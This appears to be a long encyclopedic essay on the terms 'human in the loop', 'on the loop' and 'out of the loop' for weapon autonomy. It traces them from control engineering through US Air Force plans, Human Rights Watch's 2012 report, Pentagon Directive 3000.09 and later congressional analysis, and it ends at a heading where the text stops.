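# Human in the Loop, on the Loop and out of the Loop: The Three Categories of Human Control over Weapons

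## What a control loop is, and how the phrase entered military language

Human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop are three terms for how much control a person keeps over a weapon that can act by itself. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by default, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without approval or supervision once someone has activated it. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch published similar definitions in November 2012, and the terms have since become common among diplomats, soldiers and lawyers who debate autonomous weapons.

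"The loop" was originally a control loop, an engineering term for a cycle in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses the result. Military writers later used the word for other cycles, which is one reason people who agree that a human should be "in the loop" can mean different things by it.

### Feedback, with and without a person

A household thermostat is the usual example of a control loop. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. The thermostat measures the air temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the boiler on if the room is too cold. The boiler warms the room, and the thermostat measures again. Engineers call the returning measurement feedback, and they call the arrangement closed-loop control because cause and effect run in a circle. A heater on a timer, which runs from six to eight every morning whatever the temperature, is under open-loop control.

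A little arithmetic shows what the feedback is worth. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and a heater on a fixed setting keeps the room 20 degrees warmer than the street, so the room sits at 20. Overnight the street falls to −10. The open-loop heater carries on exactly as before and the room falls to 10. Now add a controller that supplies *K* degrees' worth of extra heating for every degree by which the room falls short of 20. The room settles at 20 − 10/(1 + *K*). With *K* = 9 the room ends up one degree too cold instead of ten. (An ordinary thermostat only switches on and off, but the principle is the same.)

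Delay is the main weakness of any such system. A late correction is based on a temperature that has since changed, and strong, late corrections can make the temperature overshoot its target in one direction and then the other, by more each time.

A person can do the controller's job. A driver keeping a car in its lane looks at the road, turns the wheel and looks again. The driver is literally a human in the loop, because the signal passes through the driver and the loop does not close without them. Flight-control engineers compared human operators with the automatic devices that might replace them. They considered operators adaptable and good at picking signals out of noise, but also slow, and an operator's reaction time counted against the system like any other delay. The engineers admitted that, except in simple cases, they could not measure how useful a human was compared with an automatic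 device.

The expression was in print by 1965, when M. J. Pedelty, in a review of artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into closed-loop systems "without a human in the loop" and systems "containing a human in the loop". DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues in *The End of the Loop* for dropping the vocabulary, quotes the passage and remarks that this simple division served well for many years. Pedelty's two categories described how systems work. He also wrote that automatic control had gradually taken over more human functions throughout its history, so the idea that the human might one day be removed from the loop was there from the start.

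### Supervisory control

Many systems fit neither of Pedelty's categories well. An airline pilot, for example, enters a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces many times a second to hold them. The pilot watches the instruments, changes the settings when the route requires it, and takes over if something goes wrong. The autopilot's fast loop, which has no person in it, sits inside a slower loop that runs through the pilot.

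In what engineers call supervisory control, a human sets goals and monitors a machine that carries out the detailed actions. The idea is most closely associated with Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. In a passage that DiNapoli quotes, Sheridan traced automation from the open-loop machines of the industrial revolution through simple closed-loop control to systems that recognise patterns and learn, with the inner loop able to handle more of the work at each step.

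Supervising is attractive because it takes only some of a person's attention, while steering takes nearly all of it, so one supervisor can look after several machines. If each aircraft needs one minute of attention in every ten, one operator can in principle handle ten aircraft. Ten is the maximum because it assumes that no two aircraft ever need help at the same moment, and an emergency in one leaves the other nine unwatched.

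### Two military cycles

Armed forces also work in loops. In a strike, they find something, identify it, select it as a target, engage it (use force against it), and assess the result. The sequence is a loop because it starts again if the target is still standing. The US Air Force's version is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess, where "fix" means to establish where the target is.

The other cycle comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of war. Boyd treated combat as a contest between two decision-makers who each observe, orient (make sense of what they have observed), decide and act, a cycle known by its initials as the OODA loop. Whoever completes the cycle faster acts on a situation that the opponent has not yet taken in, so the opponent keeps making decisions for conditions that no longer hold. Delay causes the same trouble in an engineer's control loop,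 but in combat one side deliberately imposes it on the other.

Boyd's cycle describes the thinking of a person or a headquarters staff, so the human's place in it is not in question. Computers at first only helped people complete the cycle faster. The question of a person's place arises once software can do some of the orienting and deciding, because the person may then be the slowest part of the cycle.

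So "the loop" can mean the control of an aircraft's flight, a supervisor's outer loop, the sequence of a strike, or the cycle of observing and deciding, and a person can be in some of these loops but not others. For example, when an armed drone flies on autopilot but its crew approves every missile, the crew is in the loop that controls the strike but not the one that keeps the wings level.

### "Man in the loop" before 2009

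Engineers were applying feedback control to weapons long before anyone worried about the human's role in the loop. According to *Origins of the Servo Motor History*, the American inventor Lawrence Sperry applied in 1916 for a patent on an aerial torpedo steered by a small motor that moved its rudder. In 1922, General Electric began work on feedback-controlled drives for pointing naval guns, and by 1925 its engineers had an electronic version with the main elements of a modern drive.

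The study of people as parts of military systems followed in the early Cold War. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical paper on the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, describes experiments conducted from 1952 to 1954. Psychologists and programmers simulated an enemy attack on an air-defence radar station, with real personnel at their posts, to see how the personnel behaved. The psychologists called what they were studying "man-machine systems". They had trouble staying detached from the experiment because they repeatedly had to intervene in the simulation.

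Flight simulation took the same approach to the cockpit. An engineer can represent the pilot with an equation, or put a real pilot at the controls and have a computer simulate the aircraft. *Man-Machine System Simulation for Flight Vehicles* (Belsley, 1963) explains, for the second method, which cues of motion, sight and touch the pilot needs as feedback, and how much realism is worth the added complexity. Later in the decade, "Man in the Loop" was plain enough for NASA to use as the title of a volume in a series on the control of space vehicles, which also had volumes on rendezvous and docking and on attitude control during launch.

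The phrase's move from simulators to weapons is harder to document. Engineers came to speak of man-in-the-loop guidance for missiles that send back pictures from a camera in the nose, so that an operator can steer them by radio until they strike. They are usually contrasted with "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch. Radio-guided bombs date back to the Second World War, but it is uncertain when the builders of such weapons started to use the phrase. The human's role did change, because the operator of a camera-guided missile is a steering component, like the driver of a car, but can also refuse to complete the strike by turning the missile away in its last seconds if a bus pulls up beside the target.

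Missile defence separated the two. In 1983 President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet ballistic missiles that would rely partly on weapons in orbit. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, describes the computer system at the centre of the shield. Sensors would detect a launch and track the missiles and warheads. The system would give the interceptors the information they needed to hit their targets, and it would gather sensor data again after the first round of firing. Machines would carry out almost the whole targeting sequence, and human commanders would have the means to manage it. Nobody would steer an interceptor by hand, and it was unclear whether a person would even have time to authorise the firing, because the best chance of hitting a long-range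 missile comes in the few minutes while its engines are burning.

Congress responded in the late 1980s with a provision that barred strategic defences of this kind from opening fire except by "affirmative human decision". This wording does not mention a loop. On a natural reading, it requires a person to approve the firing, so a commander who merely failed to stop the system would not have made an affirmative decision. It does not specify how much one decision may cover, and a single order might release one interceptor or hundreds. It is also unclear how much the people who argued over missile defence used the phrase "man in the loop" themselves, rather than just worrying about what it describes.

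In 1965 Pedelty had treated a system without a human in the loop as a type of machine, but by the early 2000s a commander could argue that the law did not allow one. In 2003 Brian Burridge, a senior Royal Air Force officer, wrote about uncrewed aircraft in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He argued that the law of armed conflict requires someone to judge proportionality (whether the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain) and expects the human at the end of the chain to make the last assessment. He concluded, in words DiNapoli quotes, that "we cannot take the human, the commander, the analyst" out of the loop.

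### "On the loop" as a goal

Six years later, American planners proposed changing the human's role in the control loop. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), dated 18 May, laid out nearly forty years of development for uncrewed aircraft. Secretary Michael Donley and General Norton Schwartz, the service's two leaders, approved it on 23 June, according to the Air Force press release announcing it, *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009).

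"On the loop" appears in two places in the plan. The first is a list of ten assumptions, where the planners wrote that robust command and control "creates the capability of supervisory control ('man on the loop')" of uncrewed aircraft. They put the phrase in quotation marks after the engineers' term, like a nickname, and did not define it further. It seems the phrase was already in use among colleagues, though who used it first is unknown.

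The second place is a discussion of the path to autonomy, which opens with Boyd. The U.S. Air Force planners argued that faster computers were turning technology from a support for the OODA loop into a full participant in each step, and that by 2047 machines would complete the loop in micro- or nanoseconds. Observing, orienting, deciding and acting would shrink to "perceive and act". The planners wrote that "humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", a sentence that later writers echo. People would increasingly watch while machines carried out certain decisions. The planners did not list those decisions, but they wrote that advances in artificial intelligence would let systems make combat decisions within legal and policy limits without necessarily needing human input.

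At least in this document, military use of the terms was loose from the beginning. The first passage refers to the supervisor's loop and the second to Boyd's, but the plan does not note the change. Elsewhere, it classes a near-term scheme in which one pilot directs several aircraft through automated routines as automation "with man in the loop", although a control engineer would call this a clear case of supervisory control.

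The planners wanted the change for practical reasons, the first of which was a shortage of people. In 2009 one operator could control only one aircraft. Each drone might spend several hours a day flying between its base and the area it was to watch, and this uneventful journey occupied a full crew. The planners were about 100 pilots short for the medium and large aircraft, expected to need more than 1,100 crews within three to five years, and put the whole workforce, including maintainers and analysts, at nearly 15,000. Demand was rising so fast that the service would train more drone pilots that year than fighter and bomber pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009).

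Their remedy was multi-aircraft control. New software and displays would let one pilot and four sensor operators (the people who work the cameras) run up to four aircraft at once. With one pilot and one sensor operator per aircraft, four aircraft need eight people. The scheme would cut that to five, close to the saving of up to 40 per cent that the planners expected during transit. They limited it to what they called benign operations, so the early gain from taking the pilot out of continuous control was in routine flying, not in attacks.

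The other reason was speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 20 per cent of crews received new targets after take-off in the Gulf War of 1991, 43 per cent over Kosovo in 1999, and more than 90 per cent in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Commanders fighting insurgents wanted to complete the targeting cycle in minutes. But the magazine's best-known case is weak evidence that human decisions were too slow, because nearly all the time was spent on surveillance. Drones flew for 6,000 hours to find Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, and a pair of F-16 fighters then took six minutes to carry out the strike that killed him. The planners also made a better argument for speed, which was that a side that waited for a person at every step would lose the race through Boyd's OODA loop to an enemy with automated aircraft. When the plan came out, Air & Space Forces Magazine called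 this "perceive-act" idea the key to it, since it would shorten the loop.

In this setting, "on the loop" described a benefit. Donley and Schwartz presented the plan as the way to a leaner, more adaptable and more efficient air force, and their planners' use of the phrase suggests no alarm. But the U.S. Air Force wrote that letting a machine make lethal decisions depended on political and military leaders first settling whether it was appropriate at all, in what circumstances, with what limits, and who would answer for mistakes. The planners wanted that discussion to start soon, so that the matter would not be settled by default as the technology developed. Commanders would set the degree of autonomy for each type of mission, or even each phase of one, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops, and the humans watching would still be able to override the system "instantaneously".

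The promise of a human override is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. A person can override a slow machine, but when a machine decides in a microsecond, the person can at best stop its next decision. The override also needs a working radio link. The planners granted that no communications system can fully guarantee that a message will arrive, and they advised keeping crewed aircraft as a hedge in case the links failed or leaders lacked the political will for autonomous strikes.

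The U.S. Air Force still had this goal when it published its *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (SUAS) Flight Plan*, which covers 2016 to 2036 and responds to the same pressure, a demand for drones that greatly outpaced capacity and budgets. When the plan appeared, Colonel Brandon Baker, the officer in charge of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service needed to take the man "out of the loop" and put him "on the loop", with one pilot in charge of a fleet of small drones that largely ran themselves. A human would still make the decisions on airstrikes. Baker was talking about flying the aircraft, but a reader who applied the 2012 definition of "on the loop" would have misunderstood him as calling for weapons that attack unless a person stops them.

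## The three categories as published in November 2012

Three years after the Air Force had presented "on the loop" as a goal, campaigners used the phrase to argue for a ban. *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch produced with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, came out on 19 November 2012. It defined all three terms side by side and called for a treaty against the weapons with the most autonomy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, followed two days later and was the Pentagon's first public policy on the subject. It also has three classes of weapon but does not use the word "loop". Human Rights Watch soon matched the two sets of terms to each other, but they correspond closely rather than exactly, so the comparison can mislead.

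### What the machine may do and what the human must do

Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher who also taught at the Harvard clinic, wrote the report. She used "robot" for any unmanned weapon, from a remote-controlled drone upwards, and divided robots by how far people are involved in their actions:

- Human-in-the-loop weapons can pick a target and use force against it "only with a human command".
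- Human-on-the-loop weapons can do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions".
- Human-out-of-the-loop weapons can do so "without any human input or interaction".

In all three definitions the machine selects targets and delivers force, and only the human's role differs. The first definition therefore fits armed drones poorly, although they were the organisation's standard example of it. In 2012 a drone's crew did most of the target selection by watching the video, and the aircraft did very little of it.

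The SGR-1 fits better. South Korea installed this stationary sentry gun for testing on its border with the North in 2010. It detects people with heat and motion sensors and alerts a command centre, where soldiers can talk to the person. The gun fires only if a human gives the command. But the journal of an engineers' institute reported that the gun also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Docherty that the South Korean government had once made similar statements and later removed them from its websites. Docherty attached the labels to weapons, but they describe ways of using a weapon. If the SGR-1 had this mode, its setting would determine whether a human was in the loop.

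It is also unclear how much one command may cover. "Fire at that man" and "fire at anyone who crosses the line tonight" are both human commands.

The on-the-loop definition requires that someone oversee the weapon and be able to override it. It doesn't specify how closely the person must watch or how many weapons they may watch at once. Even whether the person can override a real weapon could be hard to determine. Germany's Mantis, a gun system for protecting bases from rockets and shells, detects and engages targets automatically, and according to the trade press the operator "only has to monitor" it. Docherty could not establish from her sources whether monitoring included the power to stop it. If it did not, Mantis would presumably count as out of the loop even though an operator was watching it.

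The out-of-the-loop definition is too strict if taken literally, because every weapon needs some human input, if only to deploy it and switch it on. Docherty probably meant weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, the looser wording she uses elsewhere.

Like the Air Force planners, she sometimes switched from one loop to another without saying so. She wrote that humans remained "on the loop" of the X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft that flew a programmed mission in response to an operator's mouse clicks. The X-47B carried no weapons, so the operator was on the loop of its flight and had no attack to override.

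### "Often divided"

Docherty wrote that robotic weapons are "often divided" into these categories but gave no source for the division, although her report has more than 180 notes. Five months later, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* referred to "many other sources" that used "human-in-the-loop weapon" in the same sense, but it did not name any of them.

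The closest thing to an earlier version of the categories in Docherty's notes is the Air Force's 2009 flight plan. She quoted its passage on the move from in the loop to on the loop, which ends with combat decisions made "without necessarily requiring human input". The passage describes three degrees of human involvement, but the third has no name, and the passage is a forecast of technology, not a classification of weapons. Its wording resembles Docherty's third definition, so she may have built her categories from it, although this is a guess. Other writers could well have used all three terms before 2012.

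The division helped the campaign because it let campaigners leave drones with a human in the loop out of the argument and concentrate on weapons that did not yet exist. When the report appeared, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies how such campaigns succeed, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that people had been confusing concern about autonomous weapons with concern about drones. She thought the report "distinguishes clearly" between the three categories.

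### The proviso about supervision

The proposed ban applies to "fully autonomous weapons", which Docherty defined as out-of-the-loop weapons plus those on-the-loop weapons that are "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited". The ban would therefore cover only part of the on-the-loop category.

Docherty gave the example of SWARMS, a US programme for flying many small aircraft as one group. In tests in August 2012, a single operator commanded a swarm with a laptop and a military radio. The designers intended a human to be on the loop, but many experts doubted that one person could effectively oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft. She concluded that a swarm could work as "a de facto out-of-the-loop weapon".

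Suppose two armies buy the same armed swarm, with the same software and stop button, but one assigns an operator to every three aircraft and the other assigns one to every three hundred. Both have a human on the loop, but under the proviso the second army probably has a fully autonomous weapon and the first probably does not.

Without the proviso, a government could escape the ban by fitting a stop button that nobody would ever have a real chance to press. But the proviso means that somebody has to judge how good the supervision is, because an inspector who knew only that a weapon had a human on the loop could not tell whether the treaty banned it. Docherty did not set a minimum standard for supervision, either by limiting the number of aircraft per operator or by specifying what the operator must be able to see.

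In a footnote to the proviso, Docherty cited Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured what he called lethal autonomous robots. Thurnher thought that such robots should have some form of human override, but that an operator who was "merely a rubber stamp" for each attack would not provide effective oversight. His view is useful support because he was not on the campaign's side. But an operator who rubber-stamps attacks is still approving them, and so is in the loop, while Docherty's proviso covers only weapons with a human on the loop. The ban as she defined it would therefore not cover a weapon whose operator must approve every attack and always does, even though Thurnher's objection applies to it in full.

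The defensive guns that ships and bases use against incoming missiles needed another exception. Their crews have only seconds to intervene, so the proviso might seem to apply to them. Docherty avoided this by using Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous machines. An automatic machine runs through a fixed sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car, while an autonomous one works in open and unstructured surroundings. She classed the guns as automatic. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch confirmed that it did not expect a ban to cover them. The exception is defensible, since a gun that fires at missiles from a fixed position does seem less dangerous to civilians than a roaming aircraft. However, it depends on the weapon's surroundings and targets, while the three categories concern only the human's role.

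### The terms of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon wrote its rules for people who buy, test and use weapons. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted them, and Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed them. The broadest term in the rules is "autonomous weapon system", which means a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The words "once activated" and "further" solve the problem with "any human input", because only human intervention after the weapon is switched on counts.

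A "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is more demanding than Docherty's "can override", because a weapon whose operator can intervene only after the damage is done does not meet the definition. The definition thus includes a standard for the quality of human control, whereas Docherty added hers afterwards. The glossary does not specify how much damage is unacceptable, although elsewhere it ties the phrase to the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

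A "semi-autonomous weapon system" is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The weapon itself may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. The definition also covers some fire-and-forget missiles.

All these weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The judgment may be a commander's as well as an operator's, and it concerns the use of force in general, not each attack. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular area for an hour is exercising judgment over the use of force, and the wording leaves room to argue that in some circumstances this is enough. More concretely, a weapon must finish its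 engagements in a time that fits what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for more input. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand and must include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The terms matter because they determine which weapons need special permission. Three uses can go through the ordinary procedures for buying weapons:

- Semi-autonomous weapons may apply lethal force. If one is on an unmanned platform and loses its radio link, it must not go on to attack targets that no authorised person had selected.
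- Human-supervised autonomous weapons may defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers, but may not select humans as targets.
- Autonomous weapons may apply force that is neither lethal nor physical, such as jamming, against equipment.

For any other use, two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it.

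### The two vocabularies side by side

In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch paired the two sets of terms and noted one of several mismatches between them, that the Pentagon's "autonomous" also covers supervised weapons.

| Human Rights Watch, 19 November 2012 | Department of Defense, 21 November 2012 | Where they do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop: selects targets and delivers force only with a human command | Semi-autonomous: engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | The first turns on a command, the second on who chose the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may choose the moment to fire. |
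| Human on the loop: a human oversees the weapon and can override it | Human-supervised autonomous: operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | The Pentagon's version requires the intervention to be possible in time, and classes the weapon as autonomous. |
| Human out of the loop: no human input or interaction | Autonomous: no further intervention needed after activation | The Pentagon's term includes supervised weapons and allows for the human who activates the weapon. |
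| "Fully autonomous weapon": out of the loop, or on the loop with very limited supervision | No equivalent term | A poorly supervised weapon may fail the Pentagon's definition of "human-supervised" and be simply "autonomous". |

An example shows how much the first row matters. If an operator marks three tanks on a screen and launches a weapon that finds those three and decides when to strike each one, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If another operator draws a box on a map and orders a weapon to destroy any tank inside it, most readers of the directive would call the weapon autonomous, because it picks the individual tanks. Yet it attacked only because a human commanded it to, so someone could say it had a human in the loop without obviously misusing the term.

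Human Rights Watch's review blurred this point by replacing "specific target groups" with "types of targets" in its summary of the Pentagon's definition. If an operator may select a type of target, then "any tank in this box" counts as a human selection, and the second weapon becomes semi-autonomous too. The 2012 glossary did not define "specific target group", so this looser reading was possible.

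### Did the 2012 directive require a human "in the loop"?

Human Rights Watch dated its review 15 April 2013 and issued a press release the next day, a week before the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition it was to coordinate. In the release, Human Rights Watch told journalists that the directive, "for now, requires a human being to be 'in-the-loop'" in decisions about lethal force. The review's introduction makes the same claim, referring to "the basic requirement that a human being be 'in the loop'" for lethal force. But the review also describes the exceptions over several pages, and these cast doubt on the claim.

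The claim is partly true. Under the ordinary procedures, an American weapon aimed at people had to be semi-autonomous, so a person would have selected the targets.

But supervised weapons could defend crewed bases and ships without anyone approving each shot, which in Human Rights Watch's terms puts a human on the loop. They were not allowed to select humans as targets, which might suggest that their force is not "lethal" in the relevant sense. But the guns can also fire at aircraft, and an aircraft may have a pilot in it.

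The larger difficulty is that the directive let three senior officials authorise an autonomous weapon that kills people, and did not require a human to approve each attack. The officials had to ensure that the design allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment", that there were plans for testing and that lawyers had reviewed the weapon. If the military need was urgent, they could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive all of these requirements except the legal review.

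The directive's wording supports reading it as permitting lethal autonomous weapons with senior approval, rather than forbidding them unless someone makes an exception. It says that certain uses will go through the normal procedures and that the others "must be approved" at a higher level. Human Rights Watch, however, called the senior approval a waiver of a prohibition, and called the whole directive "in effect" a moratorium. Within a week, Mark Gubrud, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, read the directive as permissive. His *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) described a presumption that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons under certain guidelines. *US killer robot policy* (2013), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 2013, complained that the directive had been "widely misperceived as one of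 caution", and cited the beliefs that a human would always decide and that there was a ten-year moratorium.

The ten years came from a clause under which the directive would expire in November 2022 unless the department renewed it. Human Rights Watch worried that the restraint would lapse with the directive. Because the expiry date applied to the whole policy, including the rule about senior approval, it looks more like routine administration than a moratorium. When the department amended the directive in 2017, it described the changes as administrative, and the amended text has no expiry date.

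The press release also contained a better summary of the directive than the one about the loop. Steve Goose, who directed the organisation's arms division, called the policy a step in the right direction, but one that "clearly leaves the door open" to lethal fully autonomous weapons. A directive that left room for such weapons could hardly also have required a human in the loop.

### The 2023 version

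The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the old text on 25 January 2023. In a Pentagon news item published the same day, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the directive's core "remains unchanged". Critics largely agreed, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version revised the original policy without radically changing it. The directive keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" word for word, still does not define it, and still does not use the word "loop".

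"Human-supervised" became "operator-supervised", and "human operator" became "operator" throughout the definitions. This makes little difference, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The new definition of "specific target group" is more useful. It gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular formation of tanks, and it excludes a type of target, such as one model of tank. The weapon that destroys any tank in the box is therefore autonomous. A less noticeable change is that "target selection" went from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged to the "identification" of a target for engagement. The new word sounds less like a decision and more like something a sensor does, although it is hard to tell whether the drafters intended that.

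Weapons like the SGR-1 may have more than one mode. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes now needs senior approval unless an exemption applies, so its makers cannot avoid the review by pointing to the mode in which a human picks the targets.

In other places the new text is more permissive. Supervised weapons are now exempt from the senior review when they defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, whereas the 2012 exemption covered only bases and platforms with people in them. They can also defend a base from another location, as part of a network. The conditions for semi-autonomous weapons no longer include the sentence about lost radio links, although a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would presumably count as autonomous and therefore need approval. Officials can still request a waiver in urgent cases, and the clause no longer rules out waiving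 the legal review, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews.

The department added its ethical principles for artificial intelligence, a working group to support the senior officials, and a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs their approval. A modified weapon now needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. Weapons must also keep their engagements within an intended geographic area, as well as an intended time.

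This text may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would protect commanders and operators if a revision limited their ability to exercise human judgment. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by early October.

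## Who has used the three categories since 2012, and who has avoided them

Less than five months after *Losing Humanity* came out, its three terms appeared in a United Nations document. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, used them in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) to explain what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He asked states to declare moratoria on some of the work on such weapons. The terms have since appeared in congressional research, American nuclear planning and guidance on civilian software, often with altered meanings. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons in Geneva have mostly avoided them.

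### Heyns and the "wider loop"

Heyns defined the weapons in almost the same words as the Pentagon's directive, and described autonomy as a continuum. He put armed drones, which have "a human in the loop", at one end and the lethal autonomous robots, with people "out of the loop", at the other.

He added a qualification that Docherty had not made. He wrote that even with the most autonomous weapons then expected, humans would remain part of "what may be called the 'wider loop'". They would program the robot's goals, decide to activate it and, if necessary, deactivate it. The robot would turn the goals into tasks and carry them out. For example, an officer who switches on a robot and sends it to hunt targets for a week is out of the loop but still in the wider loop.

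The idea of a "wider loop" avoids the problem with Docherty's definition, since no weapon literally operates without "any human input". But every weapon has somebody in its wider loop, so a government that promises to keep a human "in the loop" could mean only that someone will switch the weapon on. Heyns did not use the idea that way, and still classed autonomous weapons as out of the loop. It is less clear how a person who can deactivate a robot differs from a supervisor on the loop, though presumably the supervisor watches the whole time.

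Heyns used the term "supervised autonomy" for the arrangement with a human on the loop, in which a person monitors the robot and can override its decisions. He warned that the power to override may be small in practice, because robots often decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind a decision. In those circumstances, he wrote, humans are "de facto out of the loop", and the machine is in effect a lethal autonomous robot. Docherty had reached a similar conclusion about weak supervision, but her example was one operator with a swarm of aircraft, where more operators might help. Heyns's reasons apply even if one person watches one robot.

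Like the Air Force planners, he was inconsistent about which loop he meant. In the passages above, it is the loop in which the robot senses, "thinks" and acts. In a later passage he wrote that war had become so fast that humans were now "the weakest link in the military arsenal", and that this was taking them out of the decision-making loop, which sounds more like Boyd's. When he presented the report, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, he said that drones have a human in the loop "who takes the decision to use lethal force", whereas the computers on autonomous robots "decide who should be targeted". Using force and choosing the target are separate steps, but the difference mattered little in 2013 because a drone's crew normally did both.

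### The directive and its congressional gloss

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not use the word "loop", but the Congressional Research Service does when it explains the directive to Congress. Its *Defense Primer* (2026), by the analyst Kelley Sayler, quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and adds that the concept is "also known as 'human out of the loop'". Sayler pairs human-supervised weapons with "human on the loop" and semi-autonomous ones with "human in the loop". The *Defense Primer* (2020) pairs the terms in the same way.

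Sayler's primer uses the three terms as nicknames for official categories and changes those categories a little. It separates supervised weapons from autonomous ones, so a reader would probably not guess that the Pentagon counts a ship's gun with a supervisor as autonomous. More strangely, the primer puts "fire and forget" missiles in the human-in-the-loop class, whereas missile engineers used "man in the loop" for the opposite kind.

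Sayler also wrote in the primer that, "contrary to a number of news reports," American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Human judgment over the use of force requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than the manual control that is "often reported". Sayler does not name the reports, but Human Rights Watch's press release of April 2013 is an early example of the mistake.

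A month after the 2026 primer, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) put the correction in loop terms. The requirement for human judgment, Sayler wrote, "does not mean that such systems are operating with a human in the loop". A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

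Her subject was a quarrel in which the difference mattered. The Pentagon had reportedly asked Anthropic, an American AI company, to allow the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. If American policy already required a human in the loop, Anthropic's refusal on weapons would have cost the Pentagon nothing. On Sayler's reading the policy permits these weapons once senior officials approve them, so the refusal was a real restriction, at least on paper. (The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such AI model inside an autonomous weapon.)

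American officials have defended the directive's looser wording as deliberate. In an August 2018 white paper, quoted in the 2026 primer, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level could differ between types of warfare, and even between functions of the same weapon. A rule requiring a human in the loop would set the same level for all of them.

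In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to revise the directive. If it does, a 2023 law cited by the Congressional Research Service requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees of Congress within 30 days and explain the reasons for the change.

Some members of Congress want to mandate human control over AI weapons, a requirement that others believe already exists. Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act on 17 July 2026, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. Missile defences would be exempt.

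The bill lists oversight, approval and a human in the loop as alternatives, although approval and a human in the loop are the same thing under the 2012 definitions. Because the list ends in "or", oversight alone would seem to be enough, and a human on the loop provides oversight. The Pentagon could therefore arguably comply without putting a human in the loop, though the sponsors may have meant only to cover every possible wording.

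### British policy

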